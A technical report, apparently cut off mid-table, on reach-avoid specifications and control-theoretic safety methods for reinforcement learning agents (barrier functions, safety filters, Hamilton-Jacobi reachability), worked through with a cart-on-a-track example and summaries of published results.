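# Reach-avoid limits of control-theoretic safety methods for learning agents: barrier functions, reachability and model predictive control

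## What a reach-avoid specification says

A reach-avoid specification requires a moving system to avoid a set of bad states, reach a set of good ones, or reach the good ones without passing through the bad. For example, a drone may have to land on a pad without touching a building. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, has well-developed mathematics for such requirements, and researchers have applied it to learning agents.

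A learning agent is a program that improves its behaviour from experience. Most of the agents in this literature use reinforcement learning: the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually favours actions that lead to higher rewards. It will try bad actions many times while exploring, and even after training there is no proof that it has stopped. Three families of control methods can supply a proof. Barrier functions limit how quickly a system may approach danger. Reachability analysis finds the states from which the system can avoid danger or reach a goal. Model predictive control plans a short way ahead at every step and keeps an escape route in the plan. In their basic form, all three deal with reach-avoid requirements. Researchers disagree about how far the methods extend beyond these, and part of the disagreement is about what "reach-avoid" covers.

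### States, actions and trajectories

The state of a system is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment, with enough in the list to predict what comes next. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, count the robot's surroundings as part of it, so the positions of other cars belong to the state of a self-driving car. The action is whatever the agent can set at each control cycle, such as a motor's torque, within the limits of the hardware. Everything else that pushes the system around goes under the name of disturbance: wind, worn motors, errors in the engineer's own model. One equation ties them together:

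x(k+1) = f( x(k), u(k), d(k) )

Here x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) the action, d(k) the disturbance, and f the model of how the system moves. Running the equation forward gives a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions over time. A specification divides trajectories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A proof that an agent meets its specification usually covers every disturbance within a stated bound, but it does not cover a gust of wind that exceeds the bound.

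The running example in this report is a cart on a straight track. Its state consists of its position p in metres and its velocity v in metres per second, with v positive when the cart moves right. The action is an acceleration of at most 2 m/s² in either direction, and there is no disturbance. A wall stands at p = 10, and a charger occupies the stretch from p = 0 to p = 1. The failure set contains the states the cart must never enter, which are those with p greater than 10, so a cart that stops exactly at 10 has not failed. The target set contains the states the cart must reach, which are those with p between 0 and 1 at any speed. A cart that passes through the charger without stopping therefore counts as having reached the target, and a designer who wants it to park there has to add the condition v = 0 to the definition of the target set.

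### Avoid, reach and reach-avoid

Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A formula starts from conditions that are true or false of a single state. The cart example needs only *safe*, which is true outside the failure set, and *goal*, which is true inside the target set. Textbooks usually use single letters for conditions and write the three basic requirements as G p, F q and p U q. This report uses words because p already stands for the cart's position.

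The avoid requirement is G *safe*, read "always safe", which means the condition holds at every moment of the trajectory. Reach is F *goal*, "eventually goal", which means the condition holds at some moment, though the cart may leave afterwards. Reach-avoid is *safe* U *goal*, "safe until goal", which means the cart reaches the charger and does not hit the wall before then. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) pairs the three standard problems of reachability analysis one-to-one with these operators.

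All three can be written with the until operator. "Eventually goal" is "true until goal", where *true* is a condition that always holds, and "always safe" is "not eventually unsafe". Every formula of linear temporal logic, the version of the language that counts time in steps, can be written using only "not", "or", "until" and a "next step" operator. Nesting these operators lets the language express more complex requirements. For instance, G F *goal* puts an "eventually" inside an "always" and requires the cart to visit the charger infinitely often. Reach-avoid specifications have no such nesting, because they apply a single temporal operator directly to conditions on the current state.

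*Safe* U *goal* requires the cart to stay safe only until it reaches the charger. A cart at p = 0.5 with a speed of 7 m/s is in the charger, so it has already met the reach-avoid requirement. But it needs 12.25 m to stop at full braking and has only 9.5 m of track, so it hits the wall about 1.8 seconds later. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) consider this useful because some real rules are preconditions that lapse once the system has met them. For example, a self-driving car should not enter an intersection before it has reached a spot where the cross traffic can see it.

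If the danger persists after the cart reaches the goal, the designer wants both F *goal* and G *safe*. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call this "reach always-avoid" and distinguish it from ordinary reach-avoid. The designer can reduce it to an ordinary reach-avoid problem by first finding the states from which the cart can keep avoiding the wall, then keeping only those states in the target set. At p = 0.5, the smaller target set excludes speeds above about 6.2 m/s.

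Solving the reach problem and the avoid problem separately and keeping the states that appear in both solutions does not work. If the charger is moved to p = 12, behind the wall, a cart at rest at p = 5 can avoid the wall forever by standing still, and it can reach the charger if the avoid requirement is ignored, but no sequence of actions does both.

### Scoring a trajectory

A yes-or-no result gives an optimiser little information about how to improve a trajectory, so researchers assign each trajectory a robustness score that measures by how much it satisfies or violates the formula. The trajectory satisfies the formula if its score is zero or more and violates it otherwise.

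The score starts from a margin for each condition. The wall's margin is c = 10 − p, the remaining clearance. The charger's margin, r, is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is positive inside the charger and negative outside. "Always" becomes a minimum over time, because the condition must hold even at the worst moment, and "eventually" becomes a maximum, because one good moment is enough. "Until" combines the minimum and the maximum.

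| Requirement | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | G *safe* | lowest c over all times |
| Reach | F *goal* | highest r over all times |
| Reach-avoid | *safe* U *goal* | for each time t, take the smaller of r at t and the lowest c up to t; then take the highest of these |
| Reach always-avoid | F *goal* and G *safe* | the smaller of the reach score and the avoid score |

Suppose the cart starts at p = 5 with speed 2 and accelerates to the left at a constant 2 m/s². It reaches p = 6 after one second, turns round, and passes through the middle of the charger at about 3.3 seconds. The clearance never falls below 4, and r peaks at 0.5 in the middle of the charger, so the reach-avoid score is 0.5, the smaller of the two.

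Ordinary reinforcement learning instead adds up rewards and penalties along the way, so a large enough reward can offset a crash. Practitioners, as So and colleagues point out, end up tuning the reward and penalty weights by hand until the behaviour looks acceptable. When the score is a minimum over time, later success cannot offset a crash because it cannot raise the lowest value.

Some papers reverse the signs. Reachability researchers often measure signed distance to the target, so a negative number means success. Some authors require a score strictly above zero.

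Scores like these exist well beyond the reach-avoid class. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, uses signal temporal logic, a variant of the language that works on continuous signals and puts time limits on its operators. One of its examples requires a signal to stay between −2 and 2 for the next two time units. The score is 2 minus the largest absolute value the signal takes in that window. Hirsch and colleagues note that any temporal-logic specification has a score whose sign matches its truth. So if control methods stop at reach-avoid, it is because finding actions that make the score positive, and proving that they do, is difficult, not because richer rules can't be scored.

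### Safety and liveness

Logicians call a requirement a safety property if every violation can be detected after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it. They call it a liveness property if every finite sequence of steps can be continued in a way that satisfies it, so no finite observation can show that it has failed.

Avoid is a safety property, because a violation such as a crash happens at a definite moment. Reach is a liveness property. A cart that hasn't reached its charger after an hour may still reach it later, so even if it never does, there is no moment at which it broke the rule. Reach-avoid combines the two by requiring that the cart not crash before it reaches the charger and that it eventually get there. Adding a deadline turns reach into a safety property. If the cart must reach the charger within five seconds, any failure is definite once five seconds have passed.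 Control engineers use the words more loosely. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) treats avoiding as safety and reaching as liveness. Its main liveness example is a rocket that has to reach its landing pad within one second, which a logician would classify as a safety property because of the deadline.

The looser usage matters for the question of limits because "safety property" covers far more than "avoid". Consider the rule that once the cart has been past p = 8, it must never again go faster than 1 m/s. This is a safety property because any violation can be identified when it first occurs. But no failure set made of positions and speeds can express it. A cart at p = 3 moving at 2 m/s violates the rule only if it has been past 8, and its current state is the same whether or not it has. Showing that a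 method can enforce every avoid requirement therefore doesn't establish that it can enforce every safety property, at least not without adding the relevant history to the state.

Both definitions depend only on whether a sequence of states could continue in an acceptable way, even if a real cart could not physically follow that sequence.

### Why the failure set is not enough

Suppose the cart is at p = 7, 3 m from the wall, and moving towards it at 4 m/s. Its trajectory so far satisfies "always safe", but no action can prevent a collision. With its brakes fully on, the cart decelerates at 2 m/s² and needs v²/4 metres to stop, which is 4 m at this speed. Even if it brakes immediately, it reaches the wall after one second, still moving at 2 m/s.

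According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that break no constraint now can lead to states from which disaster is inevitable. This is why Hsu and colleagues, in their 2023 review, distinguish the constraint set, which is everything outside the failure set, from a safe set, from which the system can avoid failure for all future time. A drone flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away is in the constraint set but not in any safe set. For the cart, the largest safe set consists of the states in which the stopping distance fits into the remaining space. When the cart is moving right, that means v²/4 ≤ 10 − p, so at p = 7 the highest safe speed is about 3.5 m/s.

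Such a set is useful because the agent can always stay in it. From every state in the set, at least one action leads to another state in the set. A set with this property is called control invariant, and it reduces a guarantee about all future time to a check on a single step. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, identifies control invariance as the idea that the three families of methods share.

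### The safety filter

The check usually sits between the agent and the machine, in a component called a safety filter. The filter receives each action the agent proposes, passes it on if the system will remain safe, and otherwise replaces it. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) add in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that the filter should ideally interfere as little as possible, replacing an action only when it is incompatible with staying safe later.

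Suppose the cart's agent chooses an acceleration ten times a second, and the cart is at p = 5.5 with a speed of 4 m/s. The agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the cart would be at p = 5.91 with a speed of 4.2 m/s. It would need 4.41 m to stop and have only 4.09 m left, so the filter rejects the action. If the agent proposed to coast instead, the cart would need 4 m and have 4.1 m left, so the filter would allow it. A filter that checked only the failure set would allow both actions, and would keep allowing every action until a crash was unavoidable.

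Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the ways to act on a refusal into three types. In replacement, the filter substitutes some other safe action, such as full braking. In projection, it picks the safe action closest to the proposal, here an acceleration of about 0.48 m/s². In masking, the agent can choose only from safe actions from the start. All three kept the system safe in tests on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and replacement gave the best average performance.

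The arrangement appeals to people who train agents because the filter handles safety, and the agent can maximize reward without any information about the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares the result to a bubble-wrapped environment. But a safety filter alone doesn't make the agent reach its goal. A cart that never leaves p = 5 satisfies the filter, so getting to the charger is left to the agent or to a separate liveness filter of the kind that Borquez and colleagues build.

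### The claim of 2023

At a control conference in December 2023, Krasowski and colleagues presented a way to check learning agents against temporal-logic rules. They argued that it was needed because the existing alternatives, model predictive control, barrier functions and reachability analysis, "only handle reach-avoid safety specifications". Their reason was that such methods either determine a set of unsafe states and forbid the agent to enter it, or determine a set of safe states and force the agent to remain there.

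The reason supports a narrower claim than the one made. Forbidding a set of states is the same as confining the agent to the states outside it. Both are avoid requirements, and the sentence doesn't explain where "reach" comes in. The reason also concerns only sets of states, so its strength depends on what the designer has included in the state. The paper qualifies its claim by saying that other methods become necessary when a specification is more complex and "cannot be seamlessly translated into a reach-avoid problem". It doesn't say how much such translation can achieve or how seamless it has to be. Its test case is a robot that must dodge an obstacle by turning in a prescribed direction, and it says only that barrier functions and similar methods "cannot easily be used" to guarantee this.

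Two of the four, Hanna Krasowski and Matthias Althoff, had also worked on the survey of provably safe reinforcement learning. According to the survey, recent work covers few kinds of specification, mainly stabilisation and reach-avoid, while real rules are more involved, such as waiting at a red light and then moving off quickly but safely when it turns green. This reads more like a report of what researchers had tried up to then, which is a weaker claim than a limit on what the methods can do. The same survey lists a 2019 method by Li and colleagues that derives the barrier function for a robot arm from a formula in linear temporal logic.

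## How barrier functions keep a system inside a safe set

A barrier function gives a safety filter a single inequality for checking, from the current state, which actions keep the system inside a control invariant set. The designer chooses a function h that is at least zero on the safe set and negative outside it, and the filter limits how fast h may fall. This limit tightens near the edge of the set, so the system can move almost freely when it is far from the edge but has to slow down as it approaches.

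### The barrier condition

Most of the theory treats time as continuous and assumes that the action enters the equations of motion linearly:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

The dot marks a rate of change. The term f(x) is how the state drifts when the action u is zero, and g(x) is the effect of the action. For the cart, position changes at the rate v and velocity at the rate u. The chain rule then gives the rate at which h changes along a trajectory:

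ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u

Here ∇h is the gradient of h, which lists its slope along each component of the state. The function h is a control barrier function if every state in the safe set has at least one available action for which

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The designer also chooses α, which must increase with h and equal zero when h is zero. According to *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026), the usual choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant.

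*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) states the condition in this form. Its proof uses Nagumo's 1942 theorem. At the edge of the set, h is zero, so α(h) is also zero and the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0. A state at the edge therefore can't cross it, provided the gradient of h isn't zero there. Aaron Ames later co-wrote the 2023 claim that such methods only handle reach-avoid specifications.

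For the linear choice of α there is a more direct proof. Multiply h by e^(γt). The product changes at the rate e^(γt)(ḣ + γh), and the condition makes this rate zero or more. The product therefore never drops below its starting value, which means that

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt)

If h starts above zero, it may shrink towards zero for as long as the system runs, but it never gets there.

### The filter as a quadratic program

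At each moment the filter looks for the action closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_agent‖² subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

Limits on the action, such as the strength of a motor, are added as further constraints. The resulting problem is a quadratic program, which has a squared objective and linear constraints, and computers solve small ones quickly. Ames and colleagues mention walking robots and scale-model cars that ran controllers of this type between 200 and 1,000 times a second. With one barrier and no limits on the action, the solution has an explicit formula. The filter leaves the proposed action unchanged if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise adds the smallest correction that makes it do so.

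### A barrier for the cart

The cart's clearance, h = 10 − p, doesn't work as a barrier function because its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain the acceleration. At any given moment, the inequality therefore holds or fails regardless of what the agent does.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a way to build a better one. The designer picks an emergency manoeuvre, follows it in the model from each state, and sets h to the smallest margin that occurs along the way. The cart's manoeuvre is to brake fully until it stops, which takes v²/4 metres, so

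h = 10 − p − v²/4 when v ≥ 0

and h = 10 − p when the cart is moving left. (Reachability analysis arrives at the same function by another route, as its value function.) Ames and colleagues used a barrier of this form to keep a simulated car within 0.9 m of the centre of its lane.

When the cart is moving right, h changes at the rate −v − vu/2. Full braking, u = −2, makes this exactly zero, so an acceptable action exists from every state in the safe set. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes a cap on the acceleration:

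u ≤ 2h/v − 2

At p = 6 and v = 2, h is 3 and the cap is 1 m/s². If the agent proposes to accelerate at 2, the filter lets it accelerate at 1. The cap tightens steadily as the cart gets closer to the wall at that speed:

| Position (speed 2 m/s) | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 | 2 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 6 m | 3 | 1 m/s² |
| 7 m | 2 | 0 |
| 8 m | 1 | −1 m/s² |
| 9 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

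The constant γ sets how early the filter intervenes. At p = 6, the filter would leave the agent's action unchanged with γ = 2 but make the cart brake at 0.5 m/s² with γ = 0.5. The safe set is the same in both cases. Some earlier versions of the method required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, not only at the edge. The cart would then have to brake fully whenever it moved right, even far from the wall, so it could never set off towards the wall.

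The theorem also requires the action to change gradually with the state (Lipschitz continuity). Without this requirement, the cart could accelerate into the wall after standing still against it, because h and ḣ are both zero there for every action, which satisfies the inequality. In neighbouring states on the edge of the set, where the cart is still moving slowly right, the inequality allows only full braking. A controller whose action changes gradually must therefore brake at the wall as well.

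Outside the safe set, −α(h) is positive, so the condition makes h rise and returns a system that noise has pushed out. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage. The system returns only where some action can satisfy the condition, and the cart's brakes are too weak for that. At p = 7 and v = 4, h is −1, and full braking keeps it at −1 until the cart hits the wall.

### One function of the current state

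The requirement enters the method only through the choice of h. The result is a proof that a trajectory which starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0. Keeping h ≥ 0 is an avoid requirement, and the inequality does not refer to a goal, a deadline or what the system did earlier. A barrier in p and v therefore cannot express the rule that limits the cart to 1 m/s once it has been past p = 8.

Designers can sometimes work around this by requiring more than the rule does. Ames and colleagues describe a two-legged robot crossing stepping stones, whose foot must be over a stone at the end of each step. They note that a barrier can't enforce such an end-time constraint directly, so they drew two circles and required the moving foot to stay inside one and outside the other for the whole step. The gap between the circles narrows onto the stone, so a foot that stays in the gap lands in the right place. However,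 the filter also forbids paths that leave the gap but would still reach the stone. Designers can also let h depend on time as well as on the state, which suits rules with deadlines.

For bounded sets, the barrier condition is no stricter than it needs to be. Ames and colleagues state a converse theorem for the case where some controller keeps a system inside a closed, bounded set, described by a smooth function h with a non-zero gradient at the edge. In that case, h satisfies the barrier condition on the set for some α. It is enough for α(r) to be at least the fastest rate at which h falls among the states where h lies between 0 and r, which is finite because the set is bounded.

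In an unbounded set, there may be no finite limit on how fast h can decrease at a given value of h. Ames and colleagues give an example with two state variables, in which h = x₂ − x₁² and ḣ = x₁h + 1. At the edge of the set, where h = 0, ḣ is 1, so no trajectory leaves. But at any fixed positive h, however small, ḣ decreases without limit as x₁ goes to minus infinity, so no α can bound it. The cart's safe set is also unbounded, because the track extends indefinitely to the left, but it still has a barrier function.

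*Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) covers barrier certificates, an older, related method that only has to separate the starting states from the unsafe ones. Some safe systems have no barrier certificate, but one exists if the system would stay safe under small disturbances, the safe states are bounded, and the starting states don't touch the unsafe ones.

These theorems take the safe set as given, but finding it is the hard part in practice. Wabersich and colleagues tested a barrier on a simulated upright pendulum with a weak motor, using incoming commands that switched between full torque in one direction and the other for six seconds. The filter kept the pendulum within its limits and changed the torque smoothly. But the safe set, based on a simple quadratic formula, was notably smaller than the one they computed by reachability analysis. They call it an open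 question how to find good barriers in a principled way when the action has limits.

### Combining sets with "and" and "or"

To enforce several requirements at once, the designer can give each its own barrier and put all the inequalities into the quadratic program. But each inequality may have a solution while all of them together have none. Suppose the cart must also never drop below 1 m/s, which gives a second barrier, v − 1. At p = 9 and v = 1, the wall's barrier requires the cart to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, and the speed barrier allows no braking. The cart meets both requirements at that moment, but it can't keep meeting them, because a cart that must keep moving right at 1 m/s or more eventually reaches the wall. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, derive the exact condition under which such a program has a solution when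 the action has no limits.

Control invariance is easier to preserve when rules are combined with "or" than with "and". *SafeSpace* (2026) uses the fact that the union of control invariant sets is control invariant, because from any state in the union the system can stay in whichever set it is in. The overlap of two control invariant sets is not always control invariant, as the cart's two rules show.

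Both operations can also go into a single function. "And" becomes the smallest of the individual barriers and "or" the largest. The result has kinks where one barrier takes over from another, and at a kink the filtered action may jump. Molnar and Ames replace the maximum of N barriers with a smooth approximation:

h = (1/κ) ln(e^(κh₁) + … + e^(κh_N)) − b/κ

Without the last term this exceeds the true maximum by at most (ln N)/κ, so b = ln N is enough to keep the approximate set inside the real one. A larger κ makes the approximation tighter and the turns sharper. In their example, which they call a reach-avoid task, a rectangular robot goes round a rectangular obstacle. The robot's centre must be to the left of a box, above it, to the right of it or below it, which takes four barriers joined by "or". The robot completes the task, but the barrier only handles avoiding the obstacle. An ordinary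 controller steers the robot towards the goal, without a proof that it will always get there.

*Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (2025) covers conditions joined by nested "and"s and "or"s, and rules that require only some number of the conditions to hold. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) applies this to rules that require at least r out of p conditions at any given time. For example, a drone might have to stay in range of at least two of five beacons. Any such combination still describes one set of states, and the guarantee is still that the system stays in that set. The method can therefore handle "always stay near beacon A or beacon B", but not "visit A, and from then on stay near B", which depends on the order of events.

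### Adding a target

The older tool for reaching a goal is the Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If the controller always picks an action that makes V fall at a rate of at least γ(V), which is positive away from the goal, the state converges to the goal. This condition is also a linear inequality in the action, so one quadratic program can include both it and the barrier inequality. To make sure the program has a solution, Ames and colleagues allow the Lyapunov inequality, but not the barrier inequality, to be violated by an amount δ, and add a penalty for δ to the objective.

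In one simulation, a car tries to reach 22 m/s while staying at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. It reaches 22 m/s when traffic allows and otherwise settles at the speed of the car ahead. This is sensible, but it means the combined controller guarantees only the avoid part. It reaches the goal if the inequality for reaching it doesn't conflict with the one for staying safe.

When they do conflict, the system can get stuck. Suppose a robot can move in any direction, a long flat obstacle lies ahead, and the goal is directly behind the obstacle. The agent always proposes driving straight toward the goal. When the robot reaches the obstacle, the filter removes the part of the motion that points into it. The robot then slides along the obstacle until it is directly opposite the goal, where no sideways motion remains, and it stops there permanently. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control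 Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved that the combined program can create such resting points at the edge of the unsafe set, and that nearby trajectories converge to them. This can happen even in a linear system with one convex obstacle. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives conditions for these resting points when several obstacles overlap, and the conditions also apply to plain safety filters.

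There are remedies for deadlock. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) calls a Lyapunov function compatible with a set of barriers if the quadratic program adds no stable resting point besides the goal, and shows how to repair an incompatible function for some types of system. *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) points to designs that switch between modes, since continuous controllers have more difficulty with deadlock. Some of these designs attach a logic variable to the barrier, for example to record which way the robot is going around the obstacle. The controller then depends on this variable as well as on the physical state.

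Xue (2023), in *Reach-avoid Controllers Synthesis for Safety Critical Systems*, builds the target into the barrier itself. The simplest of his guidance-barrier functions reverses the sign of the usual condition. In every safe state outside the target, h must grow:

ḣ ≥ λh, with λ > 0

While the system is outside the target, h grows from its positive starting value at least as fast as e^(λt). The safe set is bounded, so h has a largest value there and can't keep growing. The system also can't leave through the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, so it must enter the target. This proves the reach-avoid requirement, *safe* U *goal*.

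The condition is strict because the system must move further from danger at every moment until it reaches the target. If the cart's charger were at p = 9, right by the wall, a cart starting at rest at p = 5 would have to let h fall to get there, and the condition would fail. Xue gives an example in which the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the target is a disc of radius 0.1, centred 0.3 from the middle of the safe set. The natural h is largest in the middle, which lies outside the target, so h can't rise all the way to the target. A second version, which only requires that h never fall, fails for the same reason.

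His weakest version uses two functions. The first, h, must satisfy an ordinary barrier condition near the edge of the safe set. The second, w, must increase everywhere outside the target, so it measures progress towards it. In the example, w is minus the squared distance to the target's centre. The controller that does nothing satisfies both conditions, because the system drifts into the target by itself.

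The same action still has to satisfy both conditions, and Xue's programs also allow a shortfall when no action does. In the simplest version, if the shortfall is δ, a guarantee still holds for starting states with h above δ/λ, as long as some of those states are in the target. In the weakest version, any shortfall removes the guarantee of arrival.

For barrier functions, the 2023 claim if anything overstates what the basic method can prove, which is only that the system avoids unsafe states. Proving that it also reaches a target requires an additional function or a stronger condition. Other researchers have extended the method to staying in the target and to visiting it repeatedly.

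### Barriers in the training of a learning agent

Correcting an agent's actions with a filter doesn't determine what the agent learns from the corrections. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested this by using a barrier function in two ways during training. A filter corrects each action with the explicit formula, because solving an optimization program at every step would be slow. The agent also receives a reward that depends on the barrier condition and drops when its proposed action is far from the corrected one. They aim to train an agent that no longer needs the filter.

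Training runs in small time steps, while the barrier condition assumes continuous time. For a point whose velocity the agent sets directly, h provably stays above its usual decaying bound minus an error that vanishes as the steps shrink.

Their main comparison used such a point in a square world with randomly placed obstacles. They trained four agents in 4,096 parallel simulations and tested each in 1,000 new worlds. A run counted as a success if the agent reached the goal without colliding.

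| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | not tested | 51.4% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Once the filter was removed, the agent that had trained with only the filter did worse than the agent that had never had one, apparently because it had learned to rely on the corrections. The barrier reward seems to account for nearly all of the safe behaviour that remains without the filter, since the combined method's 0.8-point lead over the reward alone could be due to chance in 1,000 runs. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion, the combined method did better than the reward alone, with 91.7% against 87.6%. Agents that trained with the filter also learned faster and avoided violations during training.

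They then trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in simulation and ran it without a filter. One barrier was the distance to the nearest obstacle, and another was the distance from the swinging foot to the front of the next stair. The robot steered around obstacles when its commands would have taken it into them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high, where a robot trained without the barriers caught its foot and stumbled.

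Both barriers depend only on the current position, so the barrier part of the specification is still a set to avoid. The agent learns to walk and climb from ordinary rewards. Without the filter, the proof no longer holds, because nothing forces each action to satisfy the inequality. In the point-robot tests, removing the filter lowered the success rate by about six percentage points.

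## How reachability analysis computes what can be reached or avoided

A barrier function is useful only if the designer can find a good one. Reachability analysis computes one from the model. For every state, it finds the best score that the controller can guarantee, and the states with an avoid score of zero or more make up the largest possible safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the type of differential equation it uses, is the form that applies most directly to learning agents. It handles reach, avoid and reach-avoid requirements in the same way. Exact computation becomes impractical beyond about five or six state variables, so researchers use neural networks to approximate the solutions to larger problems.

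### A game against the disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats control as a game between a controller, which chooses actions to raise the trajectory's score, and an imaginary opponent, which chooses the disturbance to lower it. The value function V gives the score from each state when both play optimally. The controller can complete the task against any disturbance within the stated bounds if V is positive, but the opponent can prevent it if V is negative. Other versions assign probabilities to the disturbances and compute the chance of success.

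The result depends on what each player knows. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lets the opponent respond to the controller's present and past actions but not to future ones. Real wind doesn't react to the controller, so the guarantee is conservative.

Suppose a wind can push the cart in either direction with up to 0.5 m/s². The opponent's best choice is to push steadily towards the wall. The cart can then decelerate at only 1.5 m/s², and the stopping distance grows from v²/4 to v²/3. At p = 7, the highest safe speed falls from about 3.5 m/s to 3 m/s.

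### Working backwards from the end

Trying every possible sequence of actions would take far too long. Dynamic programming finds V one step at a time instead, starting from the end of a fixed horizon. With no time left, the avoid score is simply the current clearance c. One step earlier, it is the smaller of the clearance now and the best value the controller can guarantee a step later. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, state this as a recursion, which in the cart's notation is

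V(x, k) = min{ c(x), W(x, k) }, where W(x, k) = max_u min_d V( f(x, u, d), k+1 )

Here W is the value one step later if the controller picks the best action u and the opponent then picks the worst disturbance d. The recursions for reach and reach-avoid also use r, the margin by which the state is inside the target:

| Requirement | V at the last step | V at earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | c | min{ c, W } |
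| Reach | r | max{ r, W } |
| Reach-avoid | min{ c, r } | min{ c, max{ r, W } } |

In the reach-avoid case, the system can be in the target now or get there later, so the recursion takes the better of r and W. It then caps the result at the current clearance, because nothing later can undo a crash now.

The avoid recursion is easy to run by hand for the cart if there is no wind and the acceleration stays constant during each one-second step:

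| Seconds left | V at p = 6, v = 2 | V at p = 7, v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 or more | 3 | −1 |

From p = 6, the cart brakes for one second and stops at p = 7, with a clearance of 3. From p = 7, full braking brings it to p = 10 after one second, still moving at 2 m/s, and to p = 11 after two. The starting state at p = 7 therefore counts as safe over a one-second horizon, because the cart has only just reached the wall, but not over a horizon of two seconds or more. So safe sets are generally larger for short horizons. Once the computed values stop changing as the horizon grows, they hold for all future time.

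The reach-avoid value can be positive where the avoid value is negative. For example, for the cart that speeds through the charger at 7 m/s, the reach-avoid value at p = 0.5 is 0.5 and the avoid value is −2.75.

### What the differential equation means

As the time steps shrink to zero, the avoid recursion turns into a differential equation:

min{ c − V, ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d) } = 0

The smaller of the two expressions is zero, so neither is ever negative. The first expression therefore keeps V from exceeding the current clearance. V equals the clearance if the present is the worst moment of the trajectory, and is below it if the worst moment is still to come. When V is below the clearance, the second expression must be zero, so V stays constant along the trajectory as long as both players make their best moves. At p = 6 and v = 2, the cart has a clearance of 4 and a value of 3.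 As it brakes, the value stays at 3 while the clearance shrinks, reaching 3 at p = 7.

Borquez and colleagues explain that the reach problem is the same game with the roles swapped. The controller tries to steer the system into the set, and the opponent tries to keep it out.

V often has kinks, where it has no gradient. Mathematicians therefore look for a viscosity solution, which may have kinks but must pass a test at each one based on smooth functions that touch the solution there from above or below. There is exactly one such solution for given values at the end of the horizon.

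The equation also yields a controller, which always takes the action that achieves the maximum. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the chosen action is usually an extreme one, such as full braking. Engineers therefore tend to let the agent act freely and switch to the safe controller only when V is close to zero. This switching can make the system jerky, according to *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021).

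### The avoid value is a barrier function

For the cart, the avoid value over all future time equals the barrier function h derived from the braking manoeuvre. Both are 10 − p − v²/4 when the cart is moving right and 10 − p when it is moving left.

Choi and colleagues show why the two match. Once V stops changing with time, the equation guarantees that some action keeps V from falling. The barrier condition is weaker, since it allows V to fall at a rate of up to α(V). In the safe set, V therefore satisfies it for every α, wherever V has a gradient. The cart's V has a gradient everywhere, because the term v²/4 has zero slope at v = 0. The states where V is at least zero also form the largest control invariant set that avoids failure, so the safe set of any other valid barrier function lies inside it.

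For systems whose value function has kinks, Choi and colleagues change the score by multiplying the clearance at each later time s by e^(γ(s−t)), where t is the present, and taking the lowest result. The weights are positive, so the score keeps its sign and the safe set for a given horizon stays the same. But the best controller may now let the value fall at a rate of up to γ times its size, as with an ordinary barrier function. The system can approach danger gradually, and a quadratic program can compute the filtered action.

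### Five tasks and one that includes them all

Earlier work on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability dealt with five basic tasks, each with a fixed end time T. The target and the constraints may move, like other cars in traffic. Some tasks also have a terminal set, where the system must be at time T exactly. The margin ℓ measures how far inside this set it is. Hirsch and colleagues combine all five into a generalized reach-avoid task:

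| Task | What the system must do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal set | Be in the terminal set at T | ℓ at T |
| Reach | Enter the target by T | highest r |
| Avoid | Obey the constraints until T | lowest c |
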